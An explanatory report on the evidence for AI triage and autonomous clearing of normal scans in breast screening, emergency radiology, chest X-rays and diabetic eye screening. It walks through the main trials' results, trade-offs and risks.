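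If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the triage group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one screen earlier can still spare a woman harsher treatment. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says her team plans to study the next screening round and the longer-term number of advanced cancers, which should show how much the earlier detection helps.

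### Triage and marks in the same trial

The MASAI trial changed several things at once and measured only their combined effect. Most scans went to one radiologist instead of two, which on its own would probably cause some cancers to be missed. Radiologists also saw AI marks on the most suspicious scans, which probably helped them find others. Seeing marks also let radiologists know that the AI had given the scan a high score, and that knowledge alone may have made them search harder. Separating these effects would have required more groups, such as one with triage but no marks and one with double reading and marks.

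A service that buys the triage without the marks therefore can't assume it will get MASAI's results. The trial also doesn't show that sending the highest-scoring scans to two radiologists is worthwhile, since one radiologist with marks might have found nearly as many cancers.

Lång's team is now running the same AI on the scans of women in the double-reading group, which will help to separate the effects. In both groups, two readers examine the scans that score 10, so a difference between the groups on those scans would come from the marks or from knowing the score. Scans that score 1 to 7 have no marks in either group, so a difference would mainly reflect the loss of the second reader. That comparison will be imprecise because few cancers will be found among the low-scoring scans.

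### PRAIM's "normal" tag and safety net

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every scan, but the AI affected how much attention they gave each one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software. The software worked in two ways.

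1. It tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list of work. Over the whole study, 56.7% of scans qualified.
2. It watched over the most suspicious 1.5% of scans with a "safety net". The radiologist read these scans without help. If the radiologist called one normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

The safety net is a form of second-reader mode, but it interrupts only when the radiologist and the AI strongly disagree. At least one radiologist used the AI to read the scans of 260,739 women, and the safety net showed an alert for 2,233 of them, or about 1 in 117. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers found among the 260,739 women. About 1 alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists had good reason to keep taking the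 alerts seriously.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That seems too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knew how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

The "normal" tag might tempt radiologists to only glance at a scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans that had neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged scans are probably easier to read, though, and the study has no reading times for radiologists working without the AI, so how much time the tag saved is unknown. Radiologists sometimes overruled the tag, recalling 1,905 women with tagged scans and finding 20 cancers, about 1 for every 95 recalls. A service would risk missing those cancers if nobody read the tagged scans.

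After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these pre-invasive cancers would never have become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

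### What happens when radiologists choose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, unlike in MASAI, each radiologist decided scan by scan whether to use the AI, and could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI's viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI's viewer could not enlarge all four images of a scan together for part of the study, and because marks drawn in one viewer did not display properly in the other at the consensus meeting.

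This habit can badly distort a comparison. Suppose the AI has no effect, and a radiologist reads 1,000 scans. The AI tags 600 as normal, and none of these shows cancer. The other 400 include 6 cancers. If the radiologist uses the AI's viewer for all 600 tagged scans and half of the others, the AI group contains 800 scans with 3 cancers, or 3.75 per 1,000. The remaining 200 scans also contain 3 cancers, or 15 per 1,000. Reading with the AI would seem to miss most cancers.

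The real imbalance was much smaller, with tags on 59.4% of scans in the AI group and 53.3% in the comparison group. To correct for it, Eisemann and colleagues estimated each scan's chance of being read with the AI, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a tag. They gave the most weight to scans with a chance near 50%, and little weight to scans read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI.

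Before this correction, the recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Afterwards it was slightly lower. Since the AI group had more scans tagged normal, its higher raw rate probably came from the radiologists who used the AI most, who may recall more women in general. The gain in detection also depends on the correction, because the raw rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other.

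To test the correction, the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, which left the gain in detection at 17.6%. They then ran the analysis on a comparison in which the AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check could have missed a fairly large bias. The correction also distinguishes only between tagged and untagged scans. If radiologists switched viewers because an untagged scan looked difficult, some bias would remain.

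PRAIM is still useful evidence that the design works with many radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. MASAI gives a more trustworthy estimate of how an AI arrangement affects cancer detection, because its radiologists could not choose which group each woman went into.

### Dropping most second readings in France

France already gives some scans fewer readings than others. If the first radiologist sees something suspicious, the woman goes straight to further tests. A second radiologist reads only the scans that the first called normal or benign, so second readers read a great many healthy scans to find very few cancers.

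Benoît Mesurolle, a radiologist in Clermont-Ferrand, and colleagues used old breast screening scans to test whether an AI called MammoScreen could choose which scans need a second reading. The study appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, according to RT Medical, an imaging vendor. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the study covered 55,589 scans from 42,419 women, and that the AI rated 76.6% of the scans low risk. There were 183 extra recalls, which found 12 cancers, only 1 of them in the low-risk group.

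Murphy attributes the extra recalls to the AI, but they more likely came from the second radiologists, because the trial registration in MedPath's *Evaluation of the Potential Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Solution* describes scans from 2015 to 2019 that two radiologists had already read. If so, using the AI would have avoided about 42,600 second readings and missed one cancer. The other 13,000 second readings would have found 11 cancers, roughly 1 for every 1,200 scans. Dropping the same share of second readings at random would have missed about 9 of the 12 cancers, so the AI's ratings did help identify which scans needed a second reading.

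Twelve cancers are too few to estimate the loss well. With 1 of 12 in the low-risk group, the true share could plausibly be as high as 38%. First readers might also become more careful or more hurried if they knew that most of their normal scans would have no second reader, and a study of old scans cannot measure that.

RT Medical also reports interval cancer rates of 0.47 per 1,000 scans in the low-risk group and 2.16 in the rest. Because the low-risk group was much larger, these rates work out to about 20 interval cancers there and 28 in the rest. Both radiologists had also passed those 20 scans, so skipping the second reading would not have changed the outcome for the women. Still, around 40% of the interval cancers followed scans rated low-risk, so a radiologist shouldn't treat that rating as a second opinion that the scan is normal.

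A trial registration listed by Syfrah describes a test of the same idea on new patients. In one group, a radiologist does the second reading of every scan, as usual. In the other, a radiologist reads only the scans that score above the AI's cut-off.

### Reading flagged scans first

Even where only one radiologist reads each scan, triage can change how long patients wait. *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (Marks, 2026) describes work at two Californian universities that uses AI to pick out likely cancers for faster follow-up. Women with abnormal mammograms often wait weeks to learn whether they have cancer. UC Davis' *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reports that two FDA-cleared products flagged 2% of scans and caught half of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic would have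 to offer about 20 same-day appointments for every 1,000 screened to reach 2 or 3 of the women with cancer, and the other 2 or 3 would not get faster follow-up.

In emergency imaging, where hours matter, the AI moves flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Reordering the list doesn't give radiologists more time to read scans, so any time flagged patients save is added to other patients' waits. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) calculate how much time each group gains or loses.

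In this example, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Each scan takes 30 minutes on average, but reading times vary widely. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time and always finishes the current scan before opening the next. The AI flags 20% of scans. When all scans take equally long on average, the model's formulas simplify as follows.

- Wait without AI = R / (1 − B)
- Wait for flagged scans = R / (1 − F)
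- Wait for other scans = R / ((1 − F) × (1 − B))

B is the share of time the radiologist is busy, here 0.8. F is the share of time spent on flagged scans, here 20% of 0.8, or 0.16. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the current scan, here 0.8 × 30, or 24 minutes.

Without AI, patients wait an average of 24 / 0.2, or 120 minutes. With it, patients whose scans are flagged wait an average of 24 / 0.84, or 29 minutes, and the others wait 24 / (0.84 × 0.2), or 143 minutes. One patient in five waits 91 minutes less and the other four each wait 23 minutes longer, so the overall average stays at 120. The table shows the same calculation for quieter and busier departments.

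| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without AI | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 min | 17 min | 33 min |
| 80% | 120 min | 29 min | 143 min |
| 95% | 570 min | 35 min | 704 min |

The AI makes little difference to waiting times in a quiet department. In an overloaded one, it spares flagged patients a long wait, but the others wait more than two hours longer than before. If the radiologist at 80% load also stopped mid-scan for each flagged arrival, flagged scans would wait only 6 minutes and the others 149 minutes.

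The patients most at risk are those with the disease whose scans the AI fails to flag. FDA-cleared products for detecting a blocked large artery in the brain have an average sensitivity of about 92%. In the example at 80%, patients with a blockage would wait 37 minutes on average instead of 120, but 8 in every 100 of them would wait 143. A more sensitive cut-off would catch some of those 8 but also put more healthy patients at the front of the list. If the AI flagged everyone, they would all wait 120 minutes again.

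Patients with an emergency that no AI looks for also lose time. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department with one AI for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and skull), but none for subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which is also urgent. Patients with either of the first two conditions waited less, and most of those with the third waited longer. A hospital that timed only the patients its AI was meant to help would miss this delay. Ranking the flagged scans by urgency would help the patients ranked highest, but not those with a condition that no AI looks for.

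The model assumes that, without AI, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. Many hospitals already move their sickest patients forward, so the AI would help them less. Real data support an earlier version of the model with one AI and one disease, but nobody has yet tested the version with several.

### Pulmonary embolism scans in practice

The largest study of such software in daily use suggests that patients may not see the benefits expected in theory. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scans were read by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system, which introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the list and showed an orange alert with the suspicious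 area highlighted, while other scans stayed in their existing order.

The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. For scans that showed a clot, which should have benefited most, it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. The researchers suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged findings. The number of scans also grew by 16%, so waits might have risen further without the AI. The measure also includes the time before the patient reaches the scanner, which reordering the reading list cannot shorten. Death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year stayed roughly the same.

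The number of these scans that each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take as a sign of higher productivity. But if the total number of scans grew by only 16%, most of that rise must have come from fewer radiologists reading them each month, so it does not show that anyone worked faster.

Radiologists in the study rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

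The researchers cannot tell why the rate fell from 30% to 12%. Radiologists may have learned to trust the AI because they saw that it was often correct, or they may have developed automation bias. Whether 12% is a good rejection rate depends on how many of the flags are false. Pooled studies of similar software give a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. If 15 of every 100 scanned patients had a clot, software that accurate would raise about 13 correct flags and 12 false ones, and a radiologist who rejected only 12% of all flags would be accepting many false ones. The hospital's software may well be more accurate.

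Repeat scans do not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

A hospital can check this itself by having radiologists who cannot see the AI's output reread a random sample of accepted and rejected flags each year. If the share of false alarms among accepted flags rises as rejections fall, its radiologists are deferring to the AI rather than learning from it. To check whether the reordering works, the hospital should measure the time from the end of each scan to when a radiologist opens it, for unflagged patients as well as flagged ones.

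## Letting AI clear normal scans that no radiologist will read

In AI-first triage, at least one radiologist reads every scan, even though almost all breast screening scans are normal. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* gives the share as around 97%, a figure from Vara, the company whose software PRAIM tested. Under autonomous clearing, nobody reads the scans that the AI rates as most clearly normal. This can save far more work than triage, but any disease the AI misses in those scans goes undetected until the patient has symptoms or another scan.

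### A trial that applied both strategies to every woman

The best evidence comes from AITIC, a trial in the Córdoba screening programme that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. In their earlier study there, two radiologists read every scan with AI marks. AITIC tested what would happen if radiologists read only the riskier scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the design and results. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended between March 2022 and January 2024 and assessed each woman's scan in two ways.

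1. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the scan without AI.
2. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara gave the scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 7, which had one reader in MASAI, counted as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
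| Scans cleared without a reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6%, raised detection by 15.2% and raised the recall rate by 14.8%, or about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers. The trial's non-inferiority test allowed either rate to be at most 5% worse in relative terms. Detection passed, but recall failed because the limit allowed a rise only from 4.8% to about 5.0%. Allegretto (2026) wrongly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall passed.

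A programme with arbitration, which Córdoba lacks, might avoid some of the extra recalls, but it might also miss some of the extra cancers, as the London arbitrators did.

### Cancers among the cleared scans

Every woman in the trial had a human reading. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read each of the 19,917 low-scoring scans without AI, so a "normal" score could not influence them. They found 11 cancers that the AI strategy would have left undiagnosed, or about 1 for every 1,800 women it would have cleared.

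These 11 are 5.6% of the 198 cancers that the standard strategy found, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 10%. Clearing the same number of scans at random would have missed about 126 cancers. Dividing the 11 by all 252 cancers in the trial gives 4.4%, which understates the share missed. That total includes 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found, and these could not have been in the cleared group because nobody read the cleared scans under that strategy.

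The cleared group probably also contained cancers that the radiologists missed. If women in Córdoba had interval cancers at the same rate as MASAI's double-reading group, about 55 would appear among the 31,301, some of them after low-scoring scans. Double reading misses those cancers too, so they don't count against clearing when comparing the two strategies, but a woman whose scan the AI clears has a somewhat higher risk than 1 in 1,800.

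Like ScreenTrustCAD, AITIC cannot compare interval cancers between its strategies.

### The effect of clearing and the effect of AI support

Like MASAI, the AI strategy changed two things at once, in this case by clearing low-scoring scans and giving radiologists AI support on the riskier ones. The paired design makes it possible to separate the two effects. Clearing scans missed 11 cancers that radiologists found without AI. Among the 11,384 scans that scored 8 to 10, radiologists found 187 cancers without AI and 228 with it, a net gain of 41. AI support led them to find 54 additional cancers, but they missed 13 that were found without it. All of the improvement in detection therefore came from AI support on the riskier scans, as did all of the extra recalls, since a cleared scan cannot lead to a recall.

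A service could use AI to support radiologists without letting it clear scans on its own. In the table below, two radiologists always read the higher-scoring scans with AI support, and only the handling of the low-scoring scans varies.

| Radiologists who read each low-scoring scan | Total readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| None (the AI strategy) | 22,768 | 228 |
| One | 42,685 | About 234 |
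| Two | 62,602 | 239 |

The middle row is an estimate. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that in 91% of the missed cancers, only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer, which fits 10 of the 11. A single radiologist would have found about half of those 10, plus the one that both noticed. The estimate suggests that clearing scans with AI would lose fewer detected cancers where one radiologist reads each scan, because that radiologist would already have missed about 5 of the 11.

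ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, also relays the researchers' ethical argument for clearing. They reason that leaving low-risk scans unread missed 11 cancers, while reading without AI missed 54. This compares the harm of leaving scans unread with the benefit of a separate change, reading with AI. The AI strategy as a whole missed 24 cancers that the standard strategy found, and a service could find the 54 while still reading every scan. The benefit of clearing is the time saved on 39,834 readings, about 3,600 for each cancer it missed.

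The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, and a larger share of its invasive cancers were small, slow-growing or confined to the breast. As in PRAIM, some of these extra detections may lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Mammography and tomosynthesis

Of the women in the trial, 17,333 had ordinary mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. The AI cleared similar shares of scans in the two groups, 62.1% and 65.5% respectively, but the strategy's effects differed between them.

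With ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. These rises amount to about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls, nearly all of the overall increase in both. With tomosynthesis, neither rate changed significantly, so a service that uses it should expect to save time but not to find more cancers.

Tomosynthesis also accounted for 9 of the 11 cancers among the cleared scans. That is about 1 per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with 1 per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The AI may be worse at judging tomosynthesis. Or radiologists may see more in its thin slices and so catch more of the AI's mistakes, while both miss some cancers on ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to show which explanation is right, and Allegretto notes that the researchers want further study of AI in tomosynthesis.

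### First estimates for chest X-rays

Clearing a chest X-ray is harder than clearing a mammogram because the AI has to rule out dozens of possible abnormalities instead of one disease. Louis Plesner's team in Copenhagen made the first careful estimates from old X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested an AI on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the AI as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Three chest radiologists, whose judgments served as the correct answers, found 429 of the X-rays normal. The AI cleared 120 of those (28%), or 7.8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 1 of the 617 with a critical finding.

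The hospitals' own radiology reports had missed far more, calling 28% of the abnormal X-rays normal and overlooking 39 of 597 critical ones. But the AI was set to clear an X-ray only when highly confident, so it left 1,399 of the 1,529 for a radiologist. Software that passes on more than nine in ten cases can easily miss fewer than a person who has to decide them all. The risk of letting the AI clear X-rays depends on how many of its 10 missed abnormal ones a radiologist would have caught, which can't be worked out from these totals.

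Plesner's next study varied the AI's sensitivity. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covered 1,961 patients, 1,231 with abnormal X-rays and 730 whose X-rays showed nothing that mattered. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the software was Enterprise CXR from Annalise.ai, which can detect up to 124 findings. For this study, it gave each X-ray a single probability of being abnormal. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

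| Chosen sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | About 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | About 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | About 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal X-rays and adds about 11 misses, or 15 more X-rays cleared for each added miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 13 misses, or 3 for each added miss. The second step is a much worse trade-off, which a hospital can detect only by testing several settings on its own X-rays.

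The study also compared the severity of mistakes when the AI was set to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, 87.2%. Both missed the same number of abnormal X-rays, but 27 of the AI's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. The AI's share of critical misses fell to the radiologists' level or below only when its sensitivity reached 95.4%. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner suggests that radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI does not. An AI that clears X-rays alone therefore has to be more sensitive than the radiologists it replaces to be equally safe.

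A 67-year-old woman in the study had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist noticed it and sent her for a CT scan. The AI would have cleared her X-ray at the 98.0% setting, but not at the two stricter ones.

### A year-long silent trial in Britain

Two thousand X-rays are too few to measure rare but serious misses well. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of the Annalise software on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months, without letting it affect care. The software classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

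Radiologists' reports agreed with the AI on about 11,670 of the 12,422. In 412 of the other 750 or so, the software used to sort the reports had misread the report. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged 31 of the AI's misses clinically significant.

Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, or 31 out of 63,083 X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the AI clears, the risk is 31 out of 12,422, or about 1 in 400. If the five sites had left those X-rays unread, a significant finding would have gone unreported about every 12 days. Most of the missed findings were subtle or lay behind other structures. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so they did not count any findings that both the AI and the radiologist missed, some of which may also be serious.

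As a more cautious alternative to clearing the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal, the researchers propose moving them to the back of the queue. A radiologist would still find the 31 abnormalities, but later.

### Why the gain depends on how many X-rays are normal

Clearing can save no more work than there are normal cases. At the Danish hospitals in the 2023 study, only 28% of the X-rays were normal, so even a perfect AI would have left radiologists 72% of their work. The share that an AI clears is

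N × specificity + (1 − N) × (1 − sensitivity)

where N is the share of X-rays that are normal. The next table applies ChestLink's Danish results, a specificity of 28.0% and a sensitivity of 99.1%, to three different groups of 1,000 patients.

| Normal X-rays | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 85 | 6 or 7 |
| 500 | 145 | 4 or 5 |
| 800 | 226 | 2 |

A clinic with mostly healthy patients gains in two ways: the AI clears more X-rays, and fewer of the cleared X-rays are abnormal. The real gain may be smaller, since disease can be milder and harder to see in outpatients than in hospital patients. In the Danish study, the AI cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Oxipit (2022) reports better results from 10,000 primary care X-rays in the Finnish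 city of Oulu, where ChestLink cleared 36.4% of normal X-rays with no critical misses.

According to a case study Oxipit published, about half of the chest X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre are normal, and ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of the total. The department takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and spends three to four minutes on each. Clearing them with ChestLink would save 36 to 80 minutes a day, probably towards the lower end, because normal X-rays are quicker to read than the rest.

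### Where scans already go unread

Few hospitals let AI clear normal scans without a radiologist, although the products exist. ChestLink gained European CE certification in 2022 for reporting normal chest X-rays by itself. AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit* describes how ChestLink removes these X-rays from the radiologist's list. The clearest example of its live use is at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* claims that its AI reports "up to 80%" of the clinic's routine healthy X-rays. That is far above the 25% to 53% of normal X-rays in the Danish studies, and the company does not say how many significant findings the AI missed.

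Other hospitals use similar software but keep a person involved. Leiden still has a physician confirm each result, because it understands the law to require this. The Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken began by having ChestLink draft normal reports for radiologists, and aimed to later let it report normal scans that no radiologist would read. In England, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) studied software that scores X-rays requested by family doctors. Despite the paper's title, the two trusts had installed the software as decision support.

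In September 2026, Vara announced that it had received the first CE certification for software that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The company offers it to breast screening programmes across Europe, subject to national guidelines. As evidence, Vara cites PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues in which radiologists still read every scan. Those radiologists could also see the software's "normal" tag, so they may have missed cancers that AITIC's unaided readers would have caught. AITIC tested clearing more directly, but it used Transpara, whose maker states that the product's certification does not cover unread scans.

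Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, has proposed that radiologists see a mammogram only if the AI flags it, according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings would immediately lead to deaths. AITIC gives some reason to think that leaving some scans unread need not reduce the number of cancers found overall. But its gains came from having two radiologists with AI support read each riskier scan, and an American hospital would normally have only one radiologist read it.

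### Weighing the objections

The case for clearing scans depends on what radiologists could do with the time saved. If each of the 39,834 readings that AITIC saved took 59 seconds, the Scottish average, finding the 11 lost cancers would take about 59 hours of reading per cancer. At 16 seconds, the median for PRAIM's tagged scans, it would take about 16 hours per cancer. A programme with enough radiologists may consider that a good use of their time. One that is months behind could find more cancers by spending those hours on women still waiting for a result.

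Some radiologists also doubt that every image needs an expert. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a debate at the 2025 RSNA meeting in which Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist checks by hand. Warren Gefter argued that AI was not accurate or reliable enough, and 68.4% of respondents sided with him in an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. They were voting on whether AI should interpret all chest X-rays, though, and Gefter himself said that it does well at the narrower job of picking out normal ones. Speakers also complained about invented findings, which appear in 15% to 20% of AI-written reports, but this is a problem with software that writes text and has little bearing on software that only sorts X-rays into normal and not normal.

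Incidental findings are a more serious problem. A doctor may order a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia, and the radiologist may notice a broken rib or a tumour. The 2024 Danish software scored each X-ray for 85 kinds of abnormality and used the highest score, so it could flag an unlisted abnormality only if it resembled a listed one. Hospital patients' X-rays also often show tubes and catheters that may be in the wrong place. At the 98.0% setting, the software would have cleared an X-ray showing a catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein. Clearing X-rays only for patients referred by family doctors would avoid most of the tubes, but not the unexpected tumours. Incidental findings are much less of a problem in screening mammograms, where the radiologist is looking for one disease.

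Rare diseases are hard for an AI to detect, and its performance on them is hard to test. A condition that appears on 1 chest X-ray in 5,000 would probably not appear at all in either Danish study, and Storey's 63,083 X-rays would include about 13 cases. That is too few for a hospital to learn how often the AI clears X-rays that show the condition. Radiologists miss rare diseases too, but they can follow up on an odd finding without knowing what it is.

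Earlier images help radiologists tell a new shadow from an old scar. Reviewers in Scotland dismissed many flags from an AI that did not use earlier scans, because nothing had changed since the previous mammogram. Those flags took up only some reviewing time, but an AI that clears scans without using earlier ones could miss a diagnosis if a faint shadow looks harmless alone and is alarming only because it was absent two years before. Some software does use earlier scans. Vara's, for instance, analyses up to three rounds of earlier examinations.

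The hardest problem is that nobody is there to notice when the AI gets worse. Radiologists make mistakes one at a time, and a colleague often catches them, whereas a software fault or a new X-ray machine can affect every scan in the same way. If Transpara had missed 22 cancers in Córdoba's cleared group instead of 11, that would have been one more every two months, too few for anyone to spot from the symptoms of the women who later came back. Gefter said in 2025 that there were no reliable methods for detecting such a decline as it happens.

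Vara says it has since built a monitoring system that tracks changes in equipment and daily performance at each site, and returns the site to full human reading when a signal goes outside its set limits. This should catch an abrupt failure, such as a new machine that doubles the share of scans the AI clears. It would be less likely to catch a slow loss of accuracy that leaves that share unchanged. To detect that, people still have to read some of the scans the AI has cleared.

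## Letting AI decide first in eye, tuberculosis, cervical and skin checks

Radiology departments still rarely let software clear images on its own, but several other services already let it make the first decision, and often the final one. A nurse or technician takes an image, the software assesses it, and specialists see only the patients it refers. The oldest system described here was approved in the 1990s.

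### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes no symptoms until it is advanced, so medical societies recommend a yearly eye check, but many patients never get one.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the system gives a result during the visit, without a specialist. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the rest wait for their next yearly check.

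The study behind the authorisation, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Against those grades, the AI's sensitivity was 87.2% (margin of error 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7%. About 24% of the participants had more than mild disease, so among 1,000 similar patients the AI would miss about 30 and clear about 720. Roughly 1 in 24 of the cleared patients would be wrongly cleared, compared with about 1 in 1,800 of the women whose mammograms AI cleared in Córdoba.

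That risk is easier to accept if the patient would otherwise have had no check. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. An AI that checks every patient and finds 87% of cases finds more disease than a specialist who misses nothing but sees only half of the patients.

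The AI could grade the images of 96.1% of participants. A practice should refer the others to a specialist, because an unreadable image doesn't show that the eye is healthy. A Spanish hospital programme described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* sends both unreadable and suspicious images to an ophthalmologist.

In Scotland's national screening programme, software called iGradingM replaces the first human grader. A human grader then looks only at images with suspected disease and decides whether the patient needs hospital care or just another screening. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*, this cut manual grading by more than 35%, and in 2022 Scotland was still the only part of the UK to use such software. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman,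 Charnley and colleagues, 2011) tested a related program in London and found that 4.2% of 8,271 screening visits produced images too poor to assess.

England still relies on people to grade images from about 2.7 million patients a year, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. One capable program, EyeArt, found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in a test on 30,405 English screening visits. But England's graders are trained staff without medical degrees, so software would save less there than in a country where ophthalmologists read the images.

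LumineticsCore's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Newer systems are designed to make the check cheaper. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested a version that works with a handheld camera and needs one picture of each eye instead of two. The camera covers less of the retina, so the AI has less information.

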